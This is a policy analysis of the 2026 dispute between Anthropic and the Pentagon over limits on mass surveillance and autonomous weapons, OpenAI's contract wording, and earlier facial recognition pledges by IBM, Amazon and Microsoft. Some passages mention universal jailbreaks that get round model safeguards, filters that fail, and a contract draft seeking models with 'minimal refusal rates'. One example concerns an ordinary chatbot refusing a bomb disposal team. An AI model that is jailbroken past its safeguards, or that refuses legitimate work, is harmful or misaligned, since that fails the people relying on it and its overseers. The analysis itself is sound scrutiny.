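Congress wrote much of the relevant law before anyone could analyse data in this way, so the fact that the sale of these records is legal is weak evidence that Congress approves. Anthropic was also not stopping the Pentagon from buying the records or analysing them with another company's model. Both points weaken the objection that Anthropic should have asked Congress to change the law instead of putting its own judgment above that of elected representatives.

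The argument about weapons may not last as long. Amodei accepted that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but objected that today's models are too unreliable to run them. He said the Pentagon had not accepted Anthropic's offer to work together on improving reliability. If models improve enough, that objection will no longer apply, though his separate point that such weapons need "proper guardrails, which don't exist today" would remain.

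The Pentagon could fairly answer that it is used to judging whether weapons work, and that it already tests each Claude model before deploying it. Amodei replied in a January 15 email that Anthropic's proposals came from its knowledge of how these particular models fail, and that it was not second-guessing how the military runs its operations. A developer probably knows more than its customer about how a model fails, though less about what happens on a battlefield.

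### The Pentagon's objections

The Pentagon said it had no interest in either use. If that was true, the two clauses would have restricted it little, at least in the short term. But its interests could change later, and the clauses would still bind it.

The Pentagon also complained, fairly, that the limits contained a large grey area. Suppose an intelligence unit is looking for a foreign spy and buys location records for every phone that has passed near forty American bases. To find one person, it has to search the movements of hundreds of thousands of Americans. Amodei's statement does not settle whether this is mass surveillance. The word "entirely" makes the definition of autonomous weapons similarly unclear. If an officer tells a drone which area to search and which model of tank to attack, people are arguably not entirely out of the loop.

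Peter Asaro, a scholar of autonomous weapons who co-founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, has offered two readings of the complaint. The generous one is that surveillance really has become hard to define now that AI can learn so much from ordinary data. The suspicious one is that the Pentagon wants to use AI for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and talks about a grey area to avoid saying so.

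The public evidence does not show which reading is right. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, was still exchanging draft wording with Amodei on March 4, five days after the deadline, and wrote that "we are very close here". The continued drafting fits the generous reading, since someone who wanted full discretion would have had little reason to keep negotiating the wording. But it also suggests that the grey area was small enough for the two sides to put most of it in writing.

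Even without the limits, someone would have to decide whether the search for the spy was lawful, and under "all lawful uses" that would usually be the Pentagon's own lawyers. The disagreement was largely about who should decide unclear cases like this one.

Another view is that Congress should set the rules, rather than either side. Legislators answer to voters, and a law would bind the Pentagon whichever company's model it used, while a clause in Anthropic's contract covers only Claude. Amodei's complaint that the law has not caught up with AI is a reason to change the law. But no such law existed in February, so the practical choice was between the company's limits and the Pentagon's own policies.

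The Pentagon's last objection was that a supplier should not rule on individual operations. In a memorandum of March 2, Michael wrote that Anthropic had demanded "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later said he was referring to a December 2025 meeting where, by his account, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a red line. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei had already told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

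The district court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage limits. But Michael's account of the phone call, if accurate, points to a weakness in how Anthropic offered to apply those limits. An officer who knows that Claude may never operate a weapon on its own can plan accordingly. If the officer can call the company and ask for an exception, the company has to judge that particular operation, perhaps within minutes. Anthropic may have meant the offer as a concession, but it made the limit look more like a veto over individual operations.

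### The deadline and the designation

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. According to an account that the government did not dispute, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. Alternatively, he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which he said could compel the company to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei pointed out that these threats contradicted each other, because the first implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the second implied that it was essential to it.

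Amodei refused on February 26, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience accede". He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier without disrupting its operations.

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, allowing six months for the Pentagon and some other agencies to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this barred military suppliers from using Claude even for work unrelated to their military contracts.

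The formal letter, which Anthropic received on March 4, was much narrower. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei wrote that it covered customers only when they used Claude as a direct part of their Pentagon contracts. The department then cancelled its own contracts with Anthropic and began removing Claude from its systems, according to Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. OpenAI, meanwhile, had announced its own agreement with the Pentagon.

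### Two courts disagree

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because Hegseth had relied on two laws. The first, a 2010 law, lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive systems to reduce the risk that "an adversary may sabotage" or otherwise subvert them. The second is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the measures on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic on almost all its claims on August 27. Michael had warned in his memorandum that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation, but undisputed evidence showed that the company could not access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. The government then argued mainly that it could not trust Anthropic, partly because of what the company had told the press. Lin concluded that the government had unlawfully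 retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, had given the company no proper chance to respond, and had read the 2010 law too broadly.

Lin also wrote that the Pentagon is free to choose any AI supplier. The ruling therefore protects Anthropic from a blacklist but gives it no right to sell Claude to the military with limits on its use.

The case under the 2018 law went to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. On April 8 the court refused to suspend the designation, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military purchases of AI during an active conflict. On September 25 it upheld the designation by two votes to one, with Judge Karen Henderson dissenting. The majority held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding that Claude's continued presence in its systems posed a national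 security risk, Bot Mutiny reports. It also found that Hegseth had acted within the Constitution.

The two courts applied different laws, so they could reach different results without contradicting each other. Their rulings are harder to reconcile on the Constitution, because Lin found that much the same conduct violated Anthropic's rights to free speech and due process.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. Its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. CCIA, a technology trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, argues in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision widens what counts as a supply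 chain risk and leaves contractors with less certainty. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not decided on the petition when Morse wrote on November 20.

Under the rulings so far, the government cannot enforce Trump's ban across federal agencies or Hegseth's order that military contractors cut all ties with Anthropic. The Pentagon can still exclude Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work on them.

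### Why the limits held, and the cost

Anthropic found it easier to hold out because it had given up all but two of its limits on military use. It could explain both in a page, and Hegseth had called its concerns understandable. Defending its whole usage policy would have meant explaining why the military could not use its models to design a missile.

Publishing the refusal also made it harder for Anthropic to retreat. After February 26, anyone could compare a new contract with Amodei's wording and see whether the company had conceded. The public statements later became central to Anthropic's case in California, although Lin found that they were also a large part of why the government punished it. The government denies this and says it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused privately.

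Anthropic was also willing to lose the contract, which was worth up to $200 million over two years. That was a modest sum for the company, which told the court that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". A start-up that depended on the Pentagon for most of its income could hardly have made the same choice.

That estimate assumed the measures would stay in force, and Lin blocked them within a month. Even so, more than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a competitor's model for work with the Food and Drug Administration. The government cited reports of Anthropic's growing revenue in April and June as evidence that the designation had done little harm. Lin gave this little weight because the measures were on hold by then.

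The government still had some interest in Anthropic's products. In April, White House officials discussed working with the company on its new model, Mythos, and news reports cited in the district court's order indicated that the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, had begun to deploy it.

Despite Anthropic's limits, the Pentagon could still use AI for either purpose by turning to suppliers that accepted its terms. Even with Claude, the limits depended heavily on trust, because Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked the model to do and had no technical means of stopping a forbidden use. This lack of control helped Anthropic in court, since it could hardly sabotage a model it had no access to. If Anthropic had controlled filters during military operations, it could have enforced its limits better, but the Pentagon would have had a stronger case for calling the company a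 risk.

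## OpenAI's Pentagon contract: domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Hegseth's move against Anthropic. The company said it had ruled out the same two uses Anthropic had refused to allow, along with high-stakes automated decisions. In *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI’s Deal With the Department of Defense*, Laperruque (2026) found it perplexing that the Pentagon would accept limits from OpenAI that it had just rejected from Anthropic.

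On February 28, OpenAI announced its red lines as flat prohibitions, but the contract extracts it published with them contain qualifiers. On March 2, after a public backlash, it announced additional language on surveillance. On July 8, it published general principles for its national security work.

| Text | Surveillance | Weapons | Other high-stakes decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red lines, February 28 | No "mass domestic surveillance" | No use "to direct autonomous weapons systems" | No "high-stakes automated decisions" |
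| Contract extracts, February 28 | No "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information as consistent with these authorities" | No independent direction of autonomous weapons where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control" | No taking over decisions that need a person's approval "under the same authorities" |
| Added language, March 2 | No intentional "domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals", including with commercially acquired data | No change | No change |
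| Principles, July 8 | No "unauthorized or unconstrained collection, analysis, or monitoring" at home, and no use of AI to punish people for exercising their rights | No use of force "without appropriate human judgment and accountability" | No AI that itself makes decisions with direct consequences for a person's rights, liberty or safety |

If OpenAI and the Pentagon disagree, the qualifiers in the contract matter more than the red lines in OpenAI's summary, because the Pentagon signed only the contract.

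### "Unconstrained" and "private information"

Under the February extracts, intelligence work that handles private information must comply with the Fourth Amendment, two surveillance and intelligence statutes, and Executive Order 12333, which governs much of American intelligence gathering. The extracts also prohibit "unconstrained monitoring". Techdirt objects that, under the government's framework, any rule makes monitoring "constrained". Suppose a military unit has the model read the social media posts of everyone in Ohio, but must delete its notes after 90 days. The unit could argue that the deadline is a constraint. A judge might well expect more, but the published text doesn't set a minimum level of constraint.

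The words "private information" narrowed the clause further. Axios pointed out that they would have excluded location, browsing and financial data bought from brokers, the kind of data Amodei had worried about. Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* notes that the Defense Intelligence Agency, part of the Pentagon, told Congress in 2021 that it bought such location data in bulk and did not think it needed a warrant. An agency that takes this view may not consider the data private. The clause ends with "as consistent with these authorities", which refers to the laws that the government already reads as permitting the purchases.

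OpenAI's staff at first denied there was a gap. Boaz Barak, who works on safety at the company, said the agreement did not permit analysis of bulk data bought from brokers. Katrina Mulligan, its head of national security partnerships, said the Pentagon had no legal authority to do such work, but the Pentagon's record of purchases contradicts this. She also conceded that OpenAI could not protect against an agency "buying commercially available data sets". According to Transformer, neither could point to a clause that forbade the analysis.

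Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then asked the Pentagon to rework the contract. He told employees that "we shouldn't have rushed to get this out on Friday." When Axios reported the new language, the two sides had agreed to it but not formally signed it.

### "Intentionally" and "deliberate"

The March language closed the most obvious gap in the February extracts, which arguably allowed an agency to buy phone location records to find out who attended a protest. The Pentagon "understands" the new language to prohibit deliberate tracking, surveillance or monitoring of Americans, including through the "procurement or use" of commercially acquired personal data. Read most naturally, it forbids such a purchase. The new language also omits the word "mass", so it covers surveillance of even one American.

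Transformer, citing the New York Times, reports that the talks with Anthropic broke down because the Pentagon wanted to collect and analyse commercial bulk data on Americans. Yet within days the Pentagon accepted language from OpenAI that seems to rule this out. A Pentagon official told Axios that the new language showed the dispute "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place". The Pentagon may instead have accepted the language because it reads the clause more narrowly than OpenAI does.

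The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" in the contract leave the Pentagon room to surveil Americans. Laperruque, who works on surveillance policy at the Center for Democracy & Technology, gives the example of US Special Operations Command buying bulk location data generated by a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If only 1% of the users were American, the military would have obtained sensitive information on nearly a million Americans, arguably without deliberately tracking any. EFF, a digital rights group, adds that the government has for years described its mass surveillance of Americans as incidental to the surveillance of foreigners.

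In *Military AI Policy by Contract*, Tillipman (2026) warns that compliance may come to depend on how officials describe a task rather than what it produces. An analyst might ask the model to map everyone in contact with a foreign arms dealer and receive profiles of 3,000 Americans. The analyst could say that the dealer was the only intended target, but that claim would be harder to make if the analyst then asked for more about one of the Americans by name.

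A qualifier such as "intentionally" is reasonable, because without one the Pentagon might break the contract whenever a summary of foreign news happened to mention an American's movements. But the word also exempts results that are unintended but foreseeable. Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, suggests that the contract needs either a definition of surveillance that covers foreseeable by-products or a procedure for dealing with them.

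It is also unclear what counts as surveillance. According to Laperruque, the government has long maintained that surveillance means only collecting data. On that view, an official who searches a database for a named American is not conducting surveillance, because the government already has the data. The March language partly addresses this by mentioning the "use" of commercial data, but it forbids that use only as a way of "tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", and the published text defines none of these terms. The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* reports that Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, doubted that the Pentagon would count building dossiers on private citizens as surveillance. Carson co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds.

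### "Consistent with applicable laws"

The March language begins with "Consistent with applicable laws" and names the Fourth Amendment and two statutes. These words could give the reason for the ban, which is that the law forbids the Pentagon to conduct domestic surveillance. They could also limit the ban, so that the Pentagon may conduct domestic surveillance where the law permits it.

Tillipman finds the relationship unclear on its face, but thinks the agreement's structure favours the reading that ties the ban to the law as the Pentagon interprets it. If she is right, the added sentence adds little to "all lawful purposes". Courts are usually reluctant to treat a negotiated sentence as pointless, which is a good argument against her reading. But a court might never hear the case, because the Pentagon would interpret the clause first, quite possibly in secret, and OpenAI might not learn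 of the use.

OpenAI also said that the Pentagon had "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the company's services without a new agreement. Laperruque calls this restriction meaningful because those agencies buy a great deal of data and have wide surveillance powers. But he asks whether an intelligence officer could get around it by joining a task force that has access, or by asking another part of the Pentagon to run a search. Carson told The Intercept that he did not believe the contract contained the provision. OpenAI did not publish a clause containing it.

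### The July definition of mass surveillance

OpenAI's July principles apply to its existing Pentagon work and to future customers. OpenAI wrote that David Kris, a national security expert, helped facilitate the process and that it held listening sessions with staff.

OpenAI says in the principles that it does not support the domestic use of AI for "unauthorized or unconstrained collection, analysis, or monitoring". The word "unconstrained" reappears here, but "or" makes this stricter than the February clause, because monitoring must be both authorised and constrained to avoid the ban. Including "analysis" also makes it harder for the government to argue that searching data it already holds doesn't count. The definition does not depend on anyone's intentions.

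The principles also protect more people than the contract does. The contract protects "U.S. persons and nationals", and in surveillance law a US person generally means a citizen or permanent resident. The July definition covers a government's own population "or other people within its jurisdiction", which includes a foreign student in Boston.

But OpenAI does not say who must authorise the monitoring. Suppose the defence secretary approves a 30-day programme that uses bought phone records to identify people at protests in one city. Officials could call this both authorised and constrained. OpenAI could still object if the aim was to retaliate against the protesters, because the principles separately forbid that, but officials might say they were looking for vandals. OpenAI would have a better objection under the March language, which contains no general exception for authorised surveillance,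 unless "consistent with applicable laws" amounts to one.

### When policy "requires human control"

OpenAI's red line on weapons is that nobody may use its technology to direct an autonomous weapon. The contract extract bars using the system to "independently direct autonomous weapons" only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 calls for "appropriate" human judgment, but it has no general requirement that a person control an autonomous weapon once it is active.

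The condition matters most for weapons that have not gone through the directive's senior review. Suppose the army has a missile launcher that skipped the review because an operator chooses each target. The directive treats the launcher as semi-autonomous only while the operator controls that choice, and commanders need approval to use it any other way. Pentagon policy therefore requires human control over the choice of targets, and the contract prevents OpenAI's model from taking over that control. Policy requires less for a gun that defends a base against missiles under the directive's exemption. Operators must be able to stop the gun, but they do not have to choose its targets.

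Once senior officials have approved a weapon as autonomous, such as a drone that hunts for any tank of a certain model, the directive no longer requires an operator to choose its targets. OpenAI's model could then pick out the tanks and order the attacks without clearly breaking the published clause, although the red line forbids this. OpenAI could reply that "appropriate" human judgment is a form of human control, but the Pentagon could still satisfy that requirement through the commander's decisions before launch. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*, a guest post by anonymous readers who consulted a national security law expert, notes that the US government calls "appropriate" a "flexible term" whose meaning varies between weapons.

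The word "independently" narrows the clause further. If an officer approves a list of fifty targets in one minute and the model then directs the strikes, the Pentagon could say the model is not acting independently. The directive also excludes cyber weapons, so the clause does not restrict using OpenAI's models to direct them unless another law or policy requires human control.

The extracts separately require "rigorous verification, validation, and testing" of AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems. Testing is valuable because a weapon that mistakes a bus for a tank is dangerous whoever launched it. But requiring the military to test AI before putting it in autonomous weapons implies that the military may put it there.

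### Are the July principles consistent with the red lines?

In July OpenAI wrote that people can exercise appropriate judgment without deciding separately on "every discrete system action", but that they must still make informed choices before deployment about the type of target and where and how long the system may operate. OpenAI says it will not support systems that identify, select and engage targets by themselves without "appropriate levels of human authorization and human-defined operational parameters".

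The drone that hunts tanks could meet this test. The commander has chosen the type of target, the area and the time limit, and if that decision was informed, the principles do not require anyone to approve each attack. OpenAI would give the project "heightened scrutiny" because the model performs a critical part of the targeting. It could still approve the project after that scrutiny, whereas under the February red line it would have to refuse.

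In its July announcement, OpenAI nonetheless listed the three February red lines and wrote that they "are consistent with the principles we are sharing today". They are consistent in that OpenAI can follow both. Under the principles, targeting uses are "not categorically disallowed", but this does not commit OpenAI to supporting any of them. It could keep a stricter rule for the Pentagon and decide other cases under the looser principles.

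But the two texts set different limits. OpenAI could help an allied air force with the tank-hunting drone without breaking its principles. The principles would also allow it to accept a later Pentagon contract that left out the February restriction. So "consistent" does not mean that OpenAI still rejects every use of its models to direct autonomous weapons.

The July announcement also describes the red lines as "contractual restrictions" and repeats them without qualifiers. The published clause on weapons does contain a qualifier, which makes it consistent with the July principles. Both allow a model to direct an autonomous weapon when people have made suitable decisions beforehand. The unqualified red line on weapons is inconsistent with those principles. OpenAI may have a clause that states the red line without a qualifier, but it has not published one.

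The principles set stricter limits on other high-stakes decisions than the February extracts do. The contract stops the model from taking over a decision only if existing rules require a person to approve it. The principles forbid AI systems to decide for themselves that someone meets the legal standard for arrest or surveillance, regardless of existing rules. OpenAI also wrote that human judgment must be "meaningful in practice, not merely formal", and that reviewers might defer to a system or lack the time to assess its results. This addresses a concern that Laperruque raised about Lavender, an Israeli targeting system whose operators reportedly spent less than a minute on each target.

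How OpenAI applies the principles will matter as much as their wording. OpenAI compares the principles to a common law system, in which earlier decisions build up into "case law". It promises to share those precedents with "the company", subject to legal and security obligations, but not with the public. Outsiders may therefore know that "appropriate" judgment is required but not what OpenAI has accepted as appropriate.

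### Has the contract frozen the law?

OpenAI said in its February post that the contract refers to the relevant laws and policies "as they exist today", and that use of its systems must therefore still meet those standards even if the government later relaxes them.

The published extracts support the claim only in part. The sentence about testing gives a date for Directive 3000.09, January 25, 2023, but the clause on human control refers to "Department policy" with no date. The permission to use the system for "all lawful purposes" is also undated. The years in "National Security Act of 1947" and "FISA Act of 1978" are part of the statutes' names, which lawyers normally keep using after Congress amends them.

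Mulligan said OpenAI had intended "all lawful use" to refer to the law as it stood at signing. Astral Codex Ten calls this interpretation highly non-standard and reports that the expert it consulted was very sceptical. Tillipman is more cautious, writing that nobody can assess whether the contract fixes the law at that date without the full agreement. A clause elsewhere in the contract could tie every legal reference to its February 2026 meaning.

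This matters because Trump ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 in June. In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Gallego (2026) asked about safeguards in case a revision weakened testing or curtailed commanders' ability to exercise human judgment. If the revision weakened testing, OpenAI could point to the dated reference and insist on the old testing standard. If it dropped the requirement that operators of semi-autonomous weapons choose the targets, OpenAI would have to show that "Department policy" meant the policy of February 2026 to insist on that requirement.

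Completely freezing the rules as they stood at signing would protect OpenAI's limits from later loosening, but would not make them stricter. Those rules already allow autonomous weapons and the purchase of Americans' data.

### Cloud servers, filters and cleared staff

OpenAI argued in February that cloud-only deployment, its own filters and cleared staff reinforced the contract terms, and that the agreement therefore had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's. It also said it could end the contract if the Pentagon broke the terms.

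OpenAI argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the weapon itself, while the contract allows only cloud deployment. This restriction rules out some weapons, such as drones that must keep working when an enemy jams their radio and so can't depend on a distant server. But Astral Codex Ten points out that a cloud model can steer a weapon remotely, as a human pilot can. Where the connection is good, the model could choose the targets while simpler onboard software flies the drone.

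The filters may be OpenAI's best protection because they can stop a request before the model answers, whereas a contract usually provides a remedy after someone has broken it. Tillipman accepts that the filters may offer the most meaningful protection on paper, but asks what happens if they block something lawful. OpenAI says it has full discretion over them, while the Pentagon says it may use the system for all lawful purposes. The published extracts do not establish which position prevails.

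Altman's remarks to staff in early March suggest that OpenAI's discretion depends partly on the Pentagon's goodwill. According to Tillipman, he told them, "You do not get to make operational decisions." He hoped that having the best models would encourage the government to work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them", and expected at least one competitor to offer the Pentagon whatever it wanted. Transformer adds that filters can fail. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute reported in 2025 that they could find universal jailbreaks, which reliably get around a model's safeguards, for every system they tested.

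OpenAI's security-cleared engineers and researchers could notice misuse that a filter misses, if they see the work. The Intercept notes that the Pentagon has more than 2 million service members and nearly 800,000 civilian staff. OpenAI has not explained how its experts would oversee them. Astral Codex Ten's expert was very sceptical that the Pentagon would give OpenAI's employees a meaningful role in sensitive work.

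If OpenAI discovered a violation, ending the contract might not help much, because the forbidden use would already have happened. Under ordinary federal contracts, Tillipman explains, a company in a dispute must usually keep working and seek money later. Many of the Pentagon's AI deals are reportedly "other transaction" agreements, which fall outside those rules, so the company's rights depend on what it negotiated.

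Several critics therefore think OpenAI should publish the contract. Alan Rozenshtein, a former national security lawyer at the Justice Department, told The Intercept that nothing else would clear up the confusion. He suggested that OpenAI might know its red lines were empty or understand the contract differently from the Pentagon. A former Pentagon official who had worked on AI called the word "intentional" a "get out of jail free card". Mulligan, who had promised a fuller explanation of the terms, later told a critic on X that she did not agree she was "obligated to share contract language".

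### The contract papers and "minimal refusal rates"

The Pentagon's request for "minimal refusal rates" appears in documents that The Intercept obtained through its lawsuit and reported on in September 2026. The documents total over 400 pages and cover the Pentagon's contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Many are heavily redacted.

A document labelled version "P00003" of OpenAI's contract lists "OpenAI Mission Models" among the things the company was to deliver. It defines these as models designed for national security that "have minimal refusal rates". Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI engineer, told The Intercept that this probably meant "little or no safeguards". The phrase may instead refer to refusals that hinder legitimate work, such as when an ordinary chatbot won't help a bomb disposal team. But the phrase doesn't limit which refusals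 the Pentagon wanted to remove, and OpenAI's case for its contract depends heavily on a model and filters that can refuse.

OpenAI and the Pentagon say the document was a draft the government released by mistake. OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans said the company had rejected the language, the Pentagon had agreed to remove it, and the signed contract did not contain it. A Pentagon spokesperson said the phrase "does not appear in any active Department of War contract with OpenAI". That would be true even if an earlier contract, since replaced, had contained the phrase, but Evans also said OpenAI had "never agreed" to such language.

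Some of the evidence is hard to reconcile with this account. The Intercept had asked only for final documents, and none of those it received was marked as a draft. A separate document, signed by both sides on February 6, indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to an expanded version P00003. When The Intercept asked whether the version with the refusal clause was the signed one, the Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon said it was. Hours later, after The Intercept contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the answer. Days later, the lawyer said the document was not the final version and promised the correct one, without giving a date.

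None of this proves that OpenAI signed the clause, because negotiators often give several drafts the same version number and the February 6 signature may belong to a draft without the clause. OpenAI's account also fits what Albergotti reported that month about the separate deal for GenAI.mil. OpenAI accepted "all lawful uses" in that deal but supplied the same ChatGPT other users get, with its standard guardrails, while Google and xAI had removed some restrictions from their models. The papers are better evidence of what the Pentagon wanted, assuming it wrote the draft, as Evans says. Its request closely matches Hegseth's January order to use models free from constraints on lawful military work.

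The contract for classified networks, dated February 27, has a section with the same heading about mission models, but the government has blacked out its text. The papers show that OpenAI would send engineers to work with the military. According to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, their job includes helping government staff set up and use the system, and they may work in "warfighting support settings" such as combatant commands. Engineers in those posts may well see how the military uses the model, but helping the military use it is not the same job as enforcing limits on that use.

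Evans told The Intercept that the three red lines "are also reflected in our signed agreement", and again stated them without qualifiers. The February 27 contract has a section called "System Oversight", which might show how OpenAI can check that the Pentagon respects the red lines, but the government redacted all of it. The documents The Intercept received about Google's and xAI's equivalent deals contain no such section.

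## Facial recognition and cloud services at IBM, Amazon and Microsoft

OpenAI's limits on surveillance for the Pentagon date only from February 2026. IBM, Amazon and Microsoft had all restricted their facial recognition business in June 2020, within four days of one another, during protests over the murder of George Floyd by a police officer.

IBM went first, announcing in a June 8 letter to Congress that it had withdrawn its "general purpose" facial recognition and analysis software. *IBM takes a stand on race and bias* (Bernoff, 2020) reproduces the letter. IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, also opposed using any technology for "mass surveillance, racial profiling, violations of basic human rights and freedoms" (quoted in Meyer, 2020, *IBM pulls out of facial recognition, fearing racial profiling and mass surveillance*).

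Two days later, Amazon announced a "one-year moratorium on police use" of its facial recognition technology, in a post quoted by Computer Weekly. Amazon sells the technology as part of Rekognition, a service that analyses images and video. The company said the pause would give Congress time to pass rules.

On June 11 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company would not sell facial recognition to American police forces "until we have a national law in place". *Microsoft says it won’t sell facial recognition software to police* (Los Angeles Times, 2020) reports that Smith also said Microsoft was not supplying it to any US police department at the time, so the company lost no existing police customers there by making the pledge.

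| Company | Limit announced in June 2020 | What it did not clearly cover |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | No more "general purpose" facial recognition, and opposition to "mass surveillance" | Systems built for one customer |
| Amazon | No "police use" of facial recognition for a year | Federal agencies, and uses of Rekognition that do not involve faces |
| Microsoft | No sales to "police departments in the U.S." before a national law | Federal agencies, and police in other countries |

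### IBM's contract with the Home Office

Three years later, IBM won a contract to supply a biometrics system to the Home Office, the British ministry in charge of immigration and policing. The Home Office (2023) published the award notice on July 21. Liberty Investigates' *IBM promised to back off facial recognition*, a joint investigation with The Verge, then compared the £54.7 million contract with the 2020 letter. The work starts with fingerprint matching and adds facial recognition in later stages, according to the contract notice as described in Naked Capitalism's *IBM Reneges On Its Post-George Floyd Pledge to Abandon Facial Recognition Business* (2023). BidStats' *Biometric Matcher Platform and associated Services* (2023) lists the contract's end date as June 27, 2028.

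Biometric Update, a trade publication, reports that the system is used for immigration controls, passports and visas, and criminal investigations. Critics objected mainly to one-to-many matching, in which the software compares one face with every face in a database. A passport gate compares a traveller only with the photo in her own passport, but a detective trying to identify a man from a picture searches everyone in the database, including people who have never been suspects.

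IBM's wording gives it a fairly good defence. A system built for one ministry is not a "general purpose" product, and looking for one suspect in a database differs from scanning everyone in a crowd. But if "general purpose" excludes anything built to order, IBM could supply facial recognition to any police force that commissions its own system, an odd result for a letter about racial justice and policing. The qualifier makes custom work easier to justify, the opposite of Google's 2018 principles, which treated custom work as more troubling than general-purpose tools.

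IBM had also called for US export controls on facial recognition, because foreign governments might use it "to suppress dissent". Kojo Kyerewaa of Black Lives Matter UK accused the company of being willing to "step over the body and memory of George Floyd" to win the contract. Readers who remembered only that IBM had left facial recognition had reason to feel misled, although the original announcement included the qualifier. The withdrawal was also incomplete because IBM would keep supporting existing users of its technology, according to an Axios report cited in ASIS International's *IBM Discontinues Facial Recognition Business to Advance Racial Equality* (2020).

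### Amazon and the FBI

In May 2021, Amazon extended its moratorium indefinitely (ACLU of Washington, 2021). Computer Weekly notes that Amazon gave no explanation.

The extension did not clarify who counted as police. When Amazon announced the original pause, it did not answer AP's question about whether the pause covered federal law enforcement (AP via Courthouse News, 2020).

In January 2024, FedScoop's *Justice Department discloses FBI project with Amazon Rekognition tool* reported that the Justice Department's public inventory of AI uses listed an FBI project called Tyr, then in its "initiation" phase. The project would use Rekognition "to extract information and insights from lawfully acquired images and videos", according to the description quoted in Techdirt's *FBI Looking To Use Amazon’s Facial Recognition Tech*.

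Such a project does not have to involve facial recognition. For example, an FBI agent could use Rekognition to find every picture that shows a gun among 40,000 photos from a seized laptop, which the moratorium does not forbid. If the agent searched the photos for a suspect's face instead, the moratorium would apply only if "police" includes the FBI. When FedScoop asked, neither Amazon nor the Justice Department clarified whether the FBI had access to the facial recognition features or was using them.

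Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether Amazon kept its promise. Later inventories may not help much, because the Justice Department acknowledged withholding some information from its 2025 list. The FBI doubled its AI applications that year, according to FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement, FBI Doubles AI Applications*.

### Microsoft's terms for police

Microsoft went beyond a public pledge by writing its limit into its customer terms. Fortune (2022) reported that, from June 2022, new customers also needed approval to use the company's main facial recognition service, and existing customers had a year to get it.

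In May 2024 Microsoft changed the terms for its Azure OpenAI service to forbid facial recognition "by or for a police department in the United States". Biometric Update's *Microsoft further limits law enforcement use of its facial recognition* points out that an earlier version already prohibited identifying people from images of their faces "by any user", including US police. The change therefore clarified the ban on US police but barely widened it. A November 2024 copy of Microsoft's *Code of conduct for Azure OpenAI Service* contains both rules.

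The 2024 terms also bar police anywhere from using real-time facial recognition on mobile cameras, such as those worn by officers on patrol, to identify people "in the wild". Microsoft had previously refused a California police department's request for such a system. Biometric Update suggests that police outside the United States may have more options, since this clause does not cover a fixed camera in a railway station. However, the general ban on identifying people by their faces would still stop most of them.

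By April 2025 Microsoft had merged several sets of rules into one code for all its AI services. The ban on police use now covered a "state or local police department", which leaves out federal agencies such as the FBI. The code also lets Microsoft exempt approved customers from its general ban on identifying people by their faces. A federal agency with that approval could use a model to match a face to a name, as long as it broke no other rule, but a city police department could not.

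Microsoft may have seen this as a minor wording change. The FBI is not usually called a police department, and the older code had already used "state or local police" in another passage. But the version history lists only merged documents, removed "redundancies" and some other edits, so readers would have to find the old text to see whether the ban might once have covered federal agents.

### Intercepted calls on Azure

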